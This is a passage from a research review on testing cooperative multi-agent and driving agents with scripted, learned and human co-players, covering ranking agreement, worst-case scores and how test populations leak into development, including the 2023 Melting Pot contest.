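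Sriraman and colleagues compared an agent trained only with fixed partners to one also trained with adaptive partners. They used a matching game, in which players score by choosing the same action, and a rendezvous game, in which players must meet at the same landmark. Scores are percentages of the most an agent could earn using a convention the partner knows.

| Game | Fixed partners: trained with fixed only | Fixed partners: trained with both | Adaptive partners: trained with fixed only | Adaptive partners: trained with both |
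|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, equal rewards | 77.5 | 77.3 | 85.8 | 89.8 |
| Matching, unequal rewards | 47.8 | 59.7 | 65.4 | 75.2 |
| Rendezvous, equal rewards | 98.7 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| Rendezvous, unequal rewards | 92.6 | 96.1 | 78.5 | 88.8 |

In the rendezvous game with unequal rewards, the difference between the agents grew from 3.5 points with hard-coded partners to 10.3 with adaptive ones, so a test with only hard-coded partners would have missed most of it. The matching game gives weaker support for adding adaptive partners, because with unequal rewards the difference was already 12 points with hard-coded partners and didn't grow with adaptive ones. When all the landmarks were worth the same, testing with adaptive partners revealed nothing new, since there was no better convention to steer them towards. Each result comes from only three training runs.

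The extra layer is still far from complete. With four conventions, there are four possible fixed partners and eleven sets of two or more conventions that an adaptive partner might know. Two partners that know the same conventions may differ in which one they try first and how long they stick with it. Because Sriraman and colleagues modelled the hard-coded partners on conventions that appeared in their learned population, the test could easily omit a convention that none of those training runs produced.

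### Average and worst-case scores

Most studies average an agent's scores over the test population. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* does this with its 12 cooking partners and with the three official bots it uses in Melting Pot. For Melting Pot, it reports a mean of 213.5 with a standard error of 11.2 over 300 episodes. More episodes would reduce the standard error but would not measure how well the agent does with a fourth kind of partner.

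An agent can also have a high average score while failing completely with one kind of partner included in the test. Across the 15 scripts for the corner game with unequal rewards, an agent that always goes to A would average 5.5 points, while one that knew each script's habits and always gave the best response would average 6.9. These figures assume that any script whose destination depends on where it starts reaches each of its possible corners equally often. The agent that always goes to A therefore gets about 80 per cent of the available reward while ignoring its partner, even though it earns nothing with a partner that always goes to B.

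*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) also reports each agent's lowest return with any group of partners in the test and its highest regret, which is the return of the best response minus the agent's own return. In one experiment, agents played a three-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. All agents except those trained by self-play learned with nine handwritten partners. The test used 512 random variations of those partners.

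| Training method | Average return | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the lowest return | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimise the highest regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Equal mix of partners | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

The agent with the highest worst-case return had nearly the highest regret. No agent can earn more than 3 points in three rounds with a partner that always defects, so maximising the worst-case return meant preparing for that partner. The agent learned to defect most of the time and learned little about how to respond to cooperation. Regret avoids this problem because it compares the agent's return with the best return possible with each partner, so an agent that defects against a constant defector has no regret. But calculating regret requires a best response to every partner, and a badly trained best response makes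 the agent look better than it is, as it does in the best-response ratio.

A worst-case score also depends heavily on which partners are in the test. Villin and colleagues trained agents to maximise their lowest return in a cooking game, then tested them with two held-out populations. The agents' lowest return was 224.9 in Melting Pot's official scenarios but only 66.0 with a population that the researchers had trained themselves, which differed from the training partners only in its random seed. Adding partners to a test can never raise the lowest return, so a good worst-case score with a few partners may just mean that the difficult ones are missing.

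Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee, and the same reasoning applies to a test population. If every real partner is within a distance ε of some test partner, the agent's lowest return with real partners is at most εT²R/2 below its lowest return in the test. Here T is the number of rounds and R is the largest possible reward in one round. The distance between two partners is the sum, over all actions, of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, in the situation where that sum is largest.

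In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, ε was 0.5, so a test partner's chance of cooperating could differ from a training partner's by up to 25 percentage points. With three rounds and a maximum reward of 5, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.5 × 9 × 5 / 2 = 11.25 points. The agent's lowest return in training was 3, so its return is guaranteed only to stay above −8.25, and no return in this game can be below zero. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 point, the probabilities would have to match to within about 2 percentage points in every situation. Longer games need an even closer match, because the limit on the loss grows with the square of the number of rounds.

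Nobody can check whether a test population covers the real partners without already knowing those partners, so a worst-case score can't prove that it does. An average score gives even less protection. As Villin and colleagues note, the real partners could all resemble the most difficult ones in the test population, and the agent's average return in use would then be about as low as its worst return in the test.

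## Do scripted and learned co-players give the same verdict, and does it match human partners?

An evaluator can check a test population by comparing how agents rank when they play with it and when they play with people. Wang and colleagues did this in Overcooked for three kinds of learned co-player. They recruited 152 people through a university platform and got valid data from 145, of whom 70 had played the commercial game. Each person played 14 one-minute rounds, one with each of seven agents in each of two kitchens. The agents appeared in random order, and people could tell them apart only by colour.

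The comparison ranks five of the seven agents. Three come from plain self-play, fictitious co-play and maximum-entropy training, one each. The fourth comes from COLE, which expands its pool of training partners step by step to overcome pairings that fail to cooperate. The fifth comes from hidden-utility self-play (HSP), which Chao Yu and others introduced in 2023. HSP is based on the assumption that people have preferences the agent can't see. It imitates such people with partners trained on event rewards, and trains the agent with a mix of these and maximum-entropy partners.

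In the table, 1 is the best rank, and "reward-based" partners are ZSC-Eval's own.

| Kitchen | Test partners | HSP | Max. entropy | Fictitious co-play | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| | Reward-based | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Human proxies | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Self-play policies | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
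| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| | Reward-based | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| | Human proxies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| | Self-play policies | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

The last column is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. In Counter Circuit, people ranked HSP first and COLE fourth, while the ranking with self-play partners put COLE first and HSP fourth. For both agents d is 3, so Σd² is 9 + 9 = 18 and r is 1 − 108/120 = 0.10.

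Five agents are very few for such a comparison. A random ranking of them would have about a 4 per cent chance (five of the 120 possible orders) of correlating at 0.90 or higher with any given ranking. Every group placed the self-play agent last, which raises all the correlations. Without that agent, the correlations in the two kitchens are 0.80 and 1.00 for the reward-based partners, 0.80 and 0.20 for the human proxies, and 0.40 and −0.80 for the self-play partners. An evaluator who used self-play partners in Counter Circuit would therefore have learned that self-play is a poor training method but, of the other four agents, would have picked the one that did worst with people.

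The evidence that reward-based partners are better than human proxies is weaker. The two gave the same ranking in Coordination Ring, so the whole advantage comes from Counter Circuit, where the proxies swapped the ranks of HSP and maximum-entropy training. Ranks also don't show how far apart agents are, and two agents with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that HSP makes its training partners in much the same way as they make their test partners, which could give HSP an advantage. Across their full benchmark of nine kitchens and three training population sizes, HSP ranked first in 48 per cent of cases, more often than any other method. People ranked HSP first in Counter Circuit but third in Coordination Ring. Human results exist for just these two kitchens, so nobody can tell how much of HSP's lead in the others would remain with human partners.

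Wang and colleagues included no scripted bots among the test partners in this comparison, so there is no correlation for scripts to compare with the figures for learned partners. They list the partner types used in earlier Overcooked studies, only two of which used scripted specialists. One of those two, the study that introduced HSP, also used human proxies and human players.

### Fort Attack: the same agent with scripted and learned teammates

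Two studies of the game Fort Attack compare scripted and learned co-players directly, though without human players. Three guards defend a fort against three attackers, and the tested agent replaces one guard. The agent plans by reasoning logically from rules its designers wrote, and it predicts the other players' actions with small decision trees.

In *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2022), the other players follow either hand-crafted strategies or neural-network policies that came with the game. Dodampegama and Sridharan trained the decision trees on 10,000 examples from two hand-crafted strategies and ran 100 games for each result. Whether the other players followed hand-crafted strategies or learned policies, guards won significantly more often with the tested agent than with an ordinary guard in its place. With the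 hardest learned policy, the guards' win rate rose from 7 to 16 per cent.

In *Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Dodampegama and Sridharan (2023) compared three versions of the agent over 150 games each. One version keeps the same prediction models throughout. The other two switch to whichever model best fits each player's recent moves. The simpler of these counts all wrong predictions equally, while the graded version penalizes larger errors more. The table gives the guards' win rates.

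| Version of the agent | Hand-crafted co-players | Learned co-players |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed models | 63% | 47% |
| Switches models, all errors equal | 68% | 45% |
| Switches models, graded errors | 73% | 55% |

The graded version ranked first with both kinds of co-player, while the other two swapped places. The swap could easily be due to chance, since those two were 5 and 2 percentage points apart, and with 150 games per result, the difference between two of these win rates has a standard error of five to six points.

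All three versions did worse with the learned co-players, by 16 to 23 points. This doesn't show that learned co-players are generally harder to work with. The agent's prediction models came from the hand-crafted strategies, so only those co-players were familiar to it. The attackers' policies also changed along with the guards', and the new attackers may have been stronger.

Another experiment in the 2023 study produced a clearer disagreement. Dodampegama and Sridharan added a forest that hides attackers from the other two guards but not from the tested agent. The tested agent can warn a guard when a hidden attacker is within range. They measured how often the guards won with and without these warnings.

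| Co-players | With warnings | Without warnings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted: guards stay near the fort | 73% | 58% | +15 |
| Hand-crafted: both sides spread out and shoot | 19% | 8% | +11 |
| Learned: guards stand in front and shoot continuously | 79% | 85% | −6 |
| Learned: guards try to block the fort | 42% | 41% | +1 |
| Learned: guards spread out and shoot | 46% | 43% | +3 |
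| Learned: guards move away from the fort | 18% | 17% | +1 |

A developer who tested only with the hand-crafted guards would conclude that warnings are very valuable, but with the learned guards the average effect is almost zero. Dodampegama and Sridharan explain the fall of 6 points by noting that those guards shoot continuously anyway, so a warning adds little. Another likely reason applies to all four learned policies. They came with the original game, in which every player could see every other, so nothing in their training would have taught them to act on a warning. The result may therefore reflect the learned guards' limitations as much as the usefulness of warnings.

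### Driving: replacing scripted traffic with learned traffic

Simulated driving offers a comparison with more agents. The benchmark nuPlan uses about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. A planner, the software that chooses a car's path, controls one car in a recorded scene for 15 seconds while a traffic model moves the other vehicles. The planner's score, from 0 to 100, depends on progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance. The score drops to zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

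nuPlan's standard traffic follows a script called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which speeds up or slows down according to the gap to the vehicle ahead. As Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, point out, IDM vehicles can't see cars in neighbouring lanes. They ignore a car that is trying to change lanes, then brake too hard if it pushes in anyway. A planner can exploit this passivity by driving aggressively.

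In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the script with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. They ran eight planners in both scripted and learned traffic, on a random set of scenes and a hard set. They also scored the original human driver by replaying the recorded path.

| Planner | Type | Random scenes, IDM | Random scenes, learned | Hard scenes, IDM | Hard scenes, learned |
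|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and learning | 91.3 | 90.5 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| IDM | Rules | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| RasterModel | Learned | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 60.9 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 55.7 |
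| GC-PGP | Learned | 56.5 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| Recorded human driver | – | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

On the random scenes, the eight planners finished in the same order in IDM traffic and learned traffic, although PDM-Closed's lead over Diffusion-Planner shrank from 8.4 points to 2.2. On the hard scenes, the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.71, and the leaders changed. PDM-Hybrid led Diffusion-Planner by 7.2 points in IDM traffic but trailed it by 8.3 in learned traffic. PlanTF gained 13 points and rose from fifth place to second.

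According to Hagedorn and colleagues, the hard scenes are the 20 out of 100 scenes of each type in which PDM-Closed scored lowest. This selection can lower the PDM planners' rank whatever the traffic, but it doesn't explain why their scores fell another 8 to 9 points when only the traffic changed.

Peng and colleagues conclude that realistic traffic raises the scores of learned planners and lowers those of rule-based planners. RasterModel, a learned planner, is an exception because its scores fell on both sets. The results of Hagedorn and colleagues depart further from that conclusion. They tested 14 planners with SMART, another learned traffic model, which predicts each vehicle's next movement much as a language model predicts the next word. Nearly all overall scores fell, although many planners improved in lane changes, turns and other highly interactive scenes. Planners trained to imitate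 human driving did worse in simple scenes, whereas most of Peng and colleagues' learned planners improved on a random sample of scenes.

The two studies used different sets of ordinary scenes and different kinds of traffic model. Peng and colleagues apply their network only to the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car, and the rest follow their recorded paths. This traffic may be closer to the training data of planners that learned from recorded driving. Hagedorn and colleagues set SMART to always pick the most probable movement, so planners never encounter less likely behavior from other drivers. Scores in learned traffic therefore depend on the traffic model and how it is set up.

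Familiarity may also have favoured the PDM planners in the original benchmark, because PDM-Closed extends IDM, which also controlled the surrounding traffic. But a learned planner can still do well in scripted traffic. *CaRL* (2025) presents a planner trained by reinforcement learning that scored 93.9 in replayed traffic and 93.1 in IDM traffic, ahead of PDM-Closed in both. The best openly available learned planner before it, Diffusion-Planner, was 10 points behind PDM-Closed in IDM traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues likewise found that planners trained in simulations that responded to their actions drove best and most consistently in SMART traffic. This advantage has therefore appeared with both scripted and learned co-players.

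The choice of scenes can matter as much as the choice of traffic. In 30 altered lane-change scenes, Hagedorn and colleagues found that the learned planners failed abruptly once they reached their limits, while rule-based planners still handled basic driving reasonably well. Some researchers now report results for several kinds of traffic. For example, *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its planner in replayed, IDM and SMART traffic.

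The recorded human driver provides an indirect check against people. On the random scenes, this driver scored below four of the planners in IDM traffic, which is implausible for a competent human, but above all eight in learned traffic. This suggests that learned traffic is better for judging human-like driving, but the test is biased in its favour. A replayed driver can't react, so its score drops whenever the surrounding vehicles depart from the recording. Peng and colleagues' traffic stays close to the recording partly because many of the vehicles are still following it. Neither study had people drive the other cars.

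### Hanabi: what people think of scripted and learned teammates

Several experiments have asked people to play Hanabi with both scripted and learned agents. People evaluated the agents, so the results can show which kind of teammate people prefer, but not whether a scripted bot ranks other agents as a person would.

Early results favoured scripted agents. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that people considered rule-based agents better teammates, even though learned agents had begun to outperform them. Ho Chit Siu and others studied both kinds of agent that year and observed that people don't necessarily prefer the teammate they score more with.

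*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger experiment with 241 people, three scripted agents and five learned ones. Each person played four games with each of two agents, without knowing which agents they were, and the last three games with each counted. People then rated each agent on teamwork, trust, predictability and similar qualities, which the researchers combined into a single rating.

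Whether an agent was scripted or learned was a poor guide to how much people liked it. Off-belief learning produced some of the highest-rated teammates, but another learned agent, trained with other-play, got ratings similar to those of the scripted SmartBot. RandomBot, a script that picks legal moves at random, got the lowest ratings.

Siu and colleagues also had each agent play 125 games with every other agent in a pool of five scripts, one agent that searches for good moves, and more than a dozen learned agents and variants. An agent's average score with this pool is the kind of result an evaluator would get from a mixed test population. The table shows how well that score and three others predicted people's ratings. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship.

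| Score | Correlation with ratings, all agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| With the mixed pool | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| With copies of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| With agents from other runs of the same method | – | 0.23 |
| With people | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Almost all of the mixed pool's apparent ability to predict people's ratings came from including RandomBot, an obviously poor agent. Including one such agent had also made the agreement look much better than it was for self-play in Overcooked. People gave low ratings to the two agents that scored highest in the mixed pool, which were trained with other-play and a related method called Any-Play.

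The correlations are low partly because they appear to use individual ratings, and two people can rate the same agent very differently. Even a perfect measure of an agent's average appeal would therefore correlate with those ratings at well below 1. This variation doesn't explain why the agents that did best with the pool were unpopular. The pool's average also combines results from scripts and a larger number of learned agents, so it can't show which type would have predicted the ratings better.

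Siu and colleagues suggest that visible mistakes put people off. Players could press a button when their partner made a questionable move. In 43 per cent of the presses that followed a card being played, the bot should have known the card was unplayable. A bot used as a test partner does not react to such mistakes, and a rare blunder hardly changes an average score. But these blunders probably explain little of why people liked some agents more than others. In games without people, they made up 1.2 per cent of moves for the two unpopular learned agents and about 1 per cent for the off-belief agents, which people liked.

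Whether results with artificial co-players match results with people depends on whether the evaluator cares about people's scores or their opinions. In Overcooked, Wang and colleagues found that people's rankings of the agents broadly matched the scores. In a Hanabi study, the score a person achieved with an agent was only a weak guide to how they rated it. People in that study rated an other-play agent poorly, even though board game players in an earlier study by Hu and colleagues had scored much higher with an other-play bot than with a self-play bot.

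*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses Hanabi to develop questionnaires about cooperation. In its experiment, 94 people each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. Rainbow had learned the game by playing with Piers, so it may have picked up some of Piers's habits. If people experience the two agents differently, the same difference might not appear with learned agents that had other training partners.

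### Does realism bring agreement with people?

Human proxies are the only co-players in the Overcooked comparison that learned from human play, but in Counter Circuit they matched the human ranking less well than reward-based partners did. Wang and colleagues argue that the proxies don't fully reproduce human behaviour, which is plausible given the small number of recorded games. Another possible explanation is that the reward-based partners require a wider range of responses, which may matter more than resembling people. One swapped pair of agents in one kitchen isn't enough evidence to decide between these explanations. The Hanabi study doesn't add any, because Siu and colleagues had to leave out agents that imitate people, whose developers had not released the models.

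Realism is easier to measure in driving. Peng and colleagues compared simulated and recorded traffic by how close vehicles came to colliding, and the mismatch was about four times as large for IDM as for their learned model. On a measure of variety in the vehicles' paths, recorded traffic scored 0.988, the learned model 0.987 and IDM 0.841. But the recordings only show how people reacted to human drivers. If a planner does something that no driver in the data did, there is no record of how people would have responded. A traffic model can therefore match the recordings closely and still be wrong about the situations in which planners differ from people.

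More realistic co-players may therefore help, but these experiments don't show that they reliably rank agents more as human partners would. Different kinds of co-player agree most consistently about large differences between agents, such as the weakness of plain self-play in Overcooked. They agree much less about the order of the better agents, which is usually what a developer choosing between them wants to know. Scripted bots lack even this limited comparison with people, because the Fort Attack and driving studies tested no agents with human partners and the Hanabi study didn't separate the scripts' scores from those of the learned agents.

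## How does a test population leak into development?

Scores with held-out co-players are only informative if developers haven't fitted their agents to those co-players. Leakage is any route by which information about a test population influences the development of the agents under test. Developers can adapt an agent to the test without cheating, for example by reading a description of the test bots before designing the agent, or by keeping whichever version scored highest last week. Later scores with the same co-players then tend to be higher than scores with new ones.

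Some routes are easier when the co-players are readable scripts, and others when they are learned policies that anyone can download and run.

| Route | Readable script | Downloadable learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training with the test co-players | Easy, and a developer can also write variants | Easy, even if nobody understands the policy |
| Tuning an agent, or choosing a version, by test score | Needs only the scores | Needs only the scores |
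| Designing an agent around a description | Easy, because the code states the rule | Harder, because a developer needs a written summary or has to watch games |
| Making training partners by the test's own method | Slow, because someone has to write them | Easy if the training code or the pool of partners is public |
| Recognising test co-players during play | Easy, because the rule suggests a move that will expose the bot | Possible after recording many games with the policy |
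| Reading about them in a language model's training data | Easy, because code and commentary are text | Only through written descriptions |

Tuning by score is the hardest route to notice, because it works even when developers never see the co-players.

### Training with public bots

Leibo and colleagues distribute Melting Pot, including its test population, as a public package that anyone can install with one command. Agapiou and colleagues write that "anything goes" when training agents, as long as nobody trains on the test scenarios. Developers have to enforce this rule themselves, since the scenarios run on their own machines.

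It isn't always obvious what counts as training on the test. Agapiou and colleagues didn't tune their baseline algorithms on the test score, but they tuned them partly on how much the exploiters earned in a limited set of games. Exploiters train inside test scenarios, so the test bots could have influenced settings such as the learning rate, even though the baseline agents never trained with those bots. This influence is probably small. Agapiou and colleagues also plot how each algorithm's test returns changed during training. A developer who used these plots to keep the checkpoint with the highest test return would be selecting by test score, even without training on any test scenario.

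When a bot follows a short written rule, such as tit-for-tat or the cleaning threshold of a Clean Up bot, a developer can work out a good response without training with the bot. Even a learned policy can leak through a one-line summary. For example, a designer who knows that the green planters in Allelopathic Harvest, which are learned policies, plant green knows which colour to expect.

### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

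A public contest shows several of these routes in use at once. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes how more than 600 people in over 100 teams built agents for four of the suite's games. These were Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, a Prisoner's Dilemma and Territory: Rooms. In the last, nine players claim walls with a beam and can break into one another's rooms.

AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* (2023) let entrants design their agents however they liked, and several teams submitted hard-coded programs. The bots used to test these entries were learned policies, some of them puppets. The contest therefore shows how scripted entries can exploit a mostly learned test population, but not how quickly a population of scripted test bots would lose its value.

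The contest had three phases. The organisers published 22 scenarios, including the code and details of the co-players, which teams could use as they wished. They also created 51 held-out scenarios. For ten days, teams received scores on 12 of these, three from each game, and could keep changing their agents in response. Each team then chose up to three of its submissions. The organisers ran these on all 51 held-out scenarios, including the 12 on which teams had already received scores, and counted each team's best submission.

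| Phase | Scenarios | What teams received | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | Code, details of the bots, and scores | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | Scores | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out | Final result | 80 | 23 | 8 |

Entrants may not have realised that the 12 scenarios would count. AIcrowd (2023), which hosted the contest, told them the extra score would come from "a new set of validation scenarios" with the same distribution as the final test.

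The other 39 scenarios weren't entirely new either. According to *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the organisers drew the held-out scenarios from the same distribution as the public ones, varying features such as the number of tested agents and whether the bots reciprocated, followed a convention or did both. An agent fitted to the 22 public scenarios would therefore have had some advantage in all 51.

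One entry, from MeltingTeam, trained with bots from the public scenarios. This slowed training without helping much, so the team dropped the bots from its final version. The team also tried switching between scenarios during training, but the rewards differed so much in size that training became unstable. Access to the bots therefore doesn't guarantee a higher score, though training with them may still be useful, since the team had little time to solve these problems.

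### How the winning program recognised its own side

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate program for each game. Trivedi and colleagues attribute much of the team's success to repeated refinement, in which the developers watched how the program scored in different scenarios, found its weak points and adjusted the rules. Such refinement is easier with a script than with a neural network. Trivedi and colleagues add that the games' simple rules helped, and that trained models might have had the advantage in more complex games.

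The program could also distinguish the other tested agents from the examiners' bots. In Territory: Rooms, each tested agent begins by turning and firing its beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour doesn't do the same, the agent treats it as a bot. Tested agents that meet later fire the beam once to identify themselves. With only eight other players, a tested agent should never need more than eight of these signals, so the program classifies any player that fires more often as a bot. It then attacks the bots, staying out of their line of fire and exploiting the delay before they can shoot again.

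In Clean Up, the winning agents walk to the west wall and line up. After 35 steps, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the rest eat apples. One cleaner can leave once it has seen at least two other players in the water during the last 20 steps, and the other once it has seen at least three. Some of the public bots clean only while enough others are cleaning, so the tested agents can start the work and leave the bots to continue it. Agapiou and colleagues give the same thresholds, two and three, for these bots. The developers may have taken the numbers from that description, but they could also have reached them by trial and error.

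Other teams had similar ideas. The *Appendix* describes another rule-based entry, monkey_king, whose agents also lined up in Clean Up to count their teammates. A team called rookie planned to identify its agents in Allelopathic Harvest by turning them blue, an unpopular colour, but it had mixed up the codes for red and blue and didn't notice until the last day. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, rookie wanted its agents to cooperate with one another and be more willing to defect against the bots, partly because of published information that some bots tolerate a certain number of defections before retaliating. MeltingTeam thought that cooperating only with its own agents would be ideal, but found it too hard to tell them from the bots in images, so it trained its agents simply to cooperate.

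Recognising a co-player can be part of the skill that a test with strangers should measure, as when an agent notices its partner is collecting rock and responds with paper. The winning program's signal instead identifies players from the same submission. This is useful only because all the tested agents in a game came from one team and could share a secret signal that the bots couldn't know. The signal would work just as well with new bots, whether scripted or learned. But the program would also treat a friendly stranger as an outsider, and in Territory: Rooms it would attack that stranger.

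### What the organisers concluded

Trivedi and colleagues draw three lessons, the first being that hard-coded entries overfitted to the scoring rule more than learned ones did. The organisers had assumed that learned agents wouldn't exploit the difference between tested agents and bots, but hadn't allowed for hand-written agents. High-scoring teams often left the bots with low returns, especially teams with hard-coded entries. In one recorded game, two tested agents killed the only bot and then shared the territory.

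The second lesson is that a high average across games can hide poor results in some of them. The top two teams did extremely well in some games and badly in others. Of the eight entries that the organisers analysed in detail, the winner had the lowest estimated ability in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its program tended to collect the red resources, which stand for defection. Trivedi and colleagues think that ranking by score in each game would have stopped teams from winning by doing well in only a few. They also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had expected.

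Their third lesson is that several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial play better than the tested agents' return alone. They hoped to discourage such play in future contests, including a successor with language-model agents.

Trivedi and colleagues use "overfitting" for two different problems. An entry can overfit to the particular bots in the test, in which case its score should fall when it meets different ones. It can also overfit to the scoring rule, which gave no credit for the bots' returns, and then it could keep scoring well with any number of new bots. The attacks in Territory: Rooms mainly illustrate the second problem.

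The contest doesn't show how much each advantage contributed to the winner's score. The winning program also searched for the shortest route around obstacles, which would help with any co-players. The number of teams above the baseline stayed at eight in the final, but this doesn't rule out leakage, because the final included the 12 practice scenarios and the other 39 were similar to the public ones. A better check would compare each entry's score on the 12 with its score on the 39, though an entry could do equally well on both by fitting the public bots.

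### How much can a team gain by choosing its best score?

A team can benefit from visible scores even if it learns nothing about the bots. A team that submits twice a day for ten days makes 20 submissions. Suppose, for illustration, that all 20 are equally good on average across every co-player the organisers might have used. Suppose also that with any one co-player, a submission's score differs from its average by a normally distributed random error, independent across submissions and co-players. The error's standard deviation is set at 0.2, which is an assumption rather than a measurement from the contest.

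The average over 12 co-players has a smaller error:

0.2 / √12 ≈ 0.058

The best of 20 such averages is expected to be about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value:

1.87 × 0.058 ≈ 0.11

The best visible score is therefore about 0.11 too high, even though no submission is better than the others. This is about a tenth of the gap between the worst and best baselines.

If the team enters that submission in a final with 51 scenarios, it keeps its advantage in the 12 scenarios that helped it win selection but has no expected advantage in the other 39. In a plain average over all 51, the inflation is

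(12 / 51) × 0.11 ≈ 0.025

This is much smaller, but it could still decide the order of two close teams, and a team that submitted only once wouldn't get it. The contest averaged scores within each game before combining the games, so the 12 scenarios could carry slightly more weight than they do here.

Running more episodes with the same co-players doesn't remove the error of 0.2, because that error comes from how well a submission happens to suit a particular co-player. If luck within each episode adds a separate error with a standard deviation of 0.4, the total error per co-player after n episodes is √(0.2² + 0.4²/n).

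| Episodes with each of 12 co-players | Error per co-player | Inflation of the best of 20 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Increasing the number of episodes from 20 to 80 barely changes the inflation, but increasing the number of co-players from 12 to 48 would halve the part caused by the choice of co-players. Trivedi and colleagues found that their ranking held when they discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the episodes. That is a useful check against outlier episodes, but it doesn't show how the ranking would change with different co-players.

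Counting only the best of a team's three final entries adds another selection effect. If a team chose three equally good submissions without looking at their scores, the best score over 51 scenarios would be inflated by about 0.024. Every team that entered three submissions could benefit, so this may not affect the ranking much. It matters more when comparing a team with a baseline that had only one attempt.

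Submissions from one team are unlikely to be independent. If they are small variations on one program, they will mostly do well with the same co-players, and choosing the best of them will inflate the score by less than the calculated 0.11. But developers also use each score to decide what to change next. This can fit an agent to the visible scenarios more closely than choosing among 20 finished versions would, so the inflation could also exceed 0.11.

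### Training and test partners from the same pool

Keeping some co-players out of training may not help much if the training partners were made in the same way. Knott and colleagues suspected that such an overlap had raised some of their agents' rewards in Overcooked. Someone who builds a test population of learned policies can create the same problem by reusing a training method.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) checked for this kind of overlap in *CooT*. CooT is an agent that uses its last five episodes with a partner to predict what the best response to that partner would do next. It learned from recorded games of 36 best-response policies. The training and test partners both came from an initial pool of policies rewarded for particular events, much like the partners in ZSC-Eval.

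The first check used Coordination Ring, a small Overcooked kitchen. Wang, Chuang and colleagues paired each partner with the best responses to other partners, across the training and test sets. Partners earned high returns only with their own best responses. This suggests that an agent can't succeed with a test partner simply by memorising the right response to one training partner.

But low returns don't show that the partners differ in kind. Each best response trained with one policy and could have learned habits specific to it. Two cooks with the same preference for plates might fail together, as Hanabi agents from separate runs of the same training method do. An agent that trained with dozens of cooks from the pool could still learn what they have in common, which would help it with the test cooks.

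In the second check, Wang, Chuang and colleagues compared how training and test partners acted in 10,000 randomly chosen situations. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. The average divergence was 0.331 between training and test partners and 0.298 between a random policy and the test partners. They conclude that the training partners were less like the test partners than a random policy was.

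That comparison can be misleading, because a random policy gives some probability to every action and so always overlaps a little with any other policy. Suppose two cooks each have six possible actions and choose one with certainty in each situation. If they choose the same action in a third of situations, their average divergence is 0.667 bits. A random policy matches either cook only a sixth of the time, but its divergence from that cook is 0.655 bits. The random policy therefore appears slightly more similar to each cook than the other cook does, although it agrees with them half as often.

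Wang, Chuang and colleagues also tested CooT and three other agents with two new sets of partners. They had chosen the original set to require varied responses but drew the new ones at random. In a separate experiment, 36 people played with all four agents in the same kitchen. The table gives the average returns, where behaviour cloning means imitating the recorded best responses.

| Agent | Original partners | Second set | Third set | People |
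|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 63.5 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 41.1 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 40.5 |
| Maximum-entropy training | 40.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 | 53.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 51.0 |

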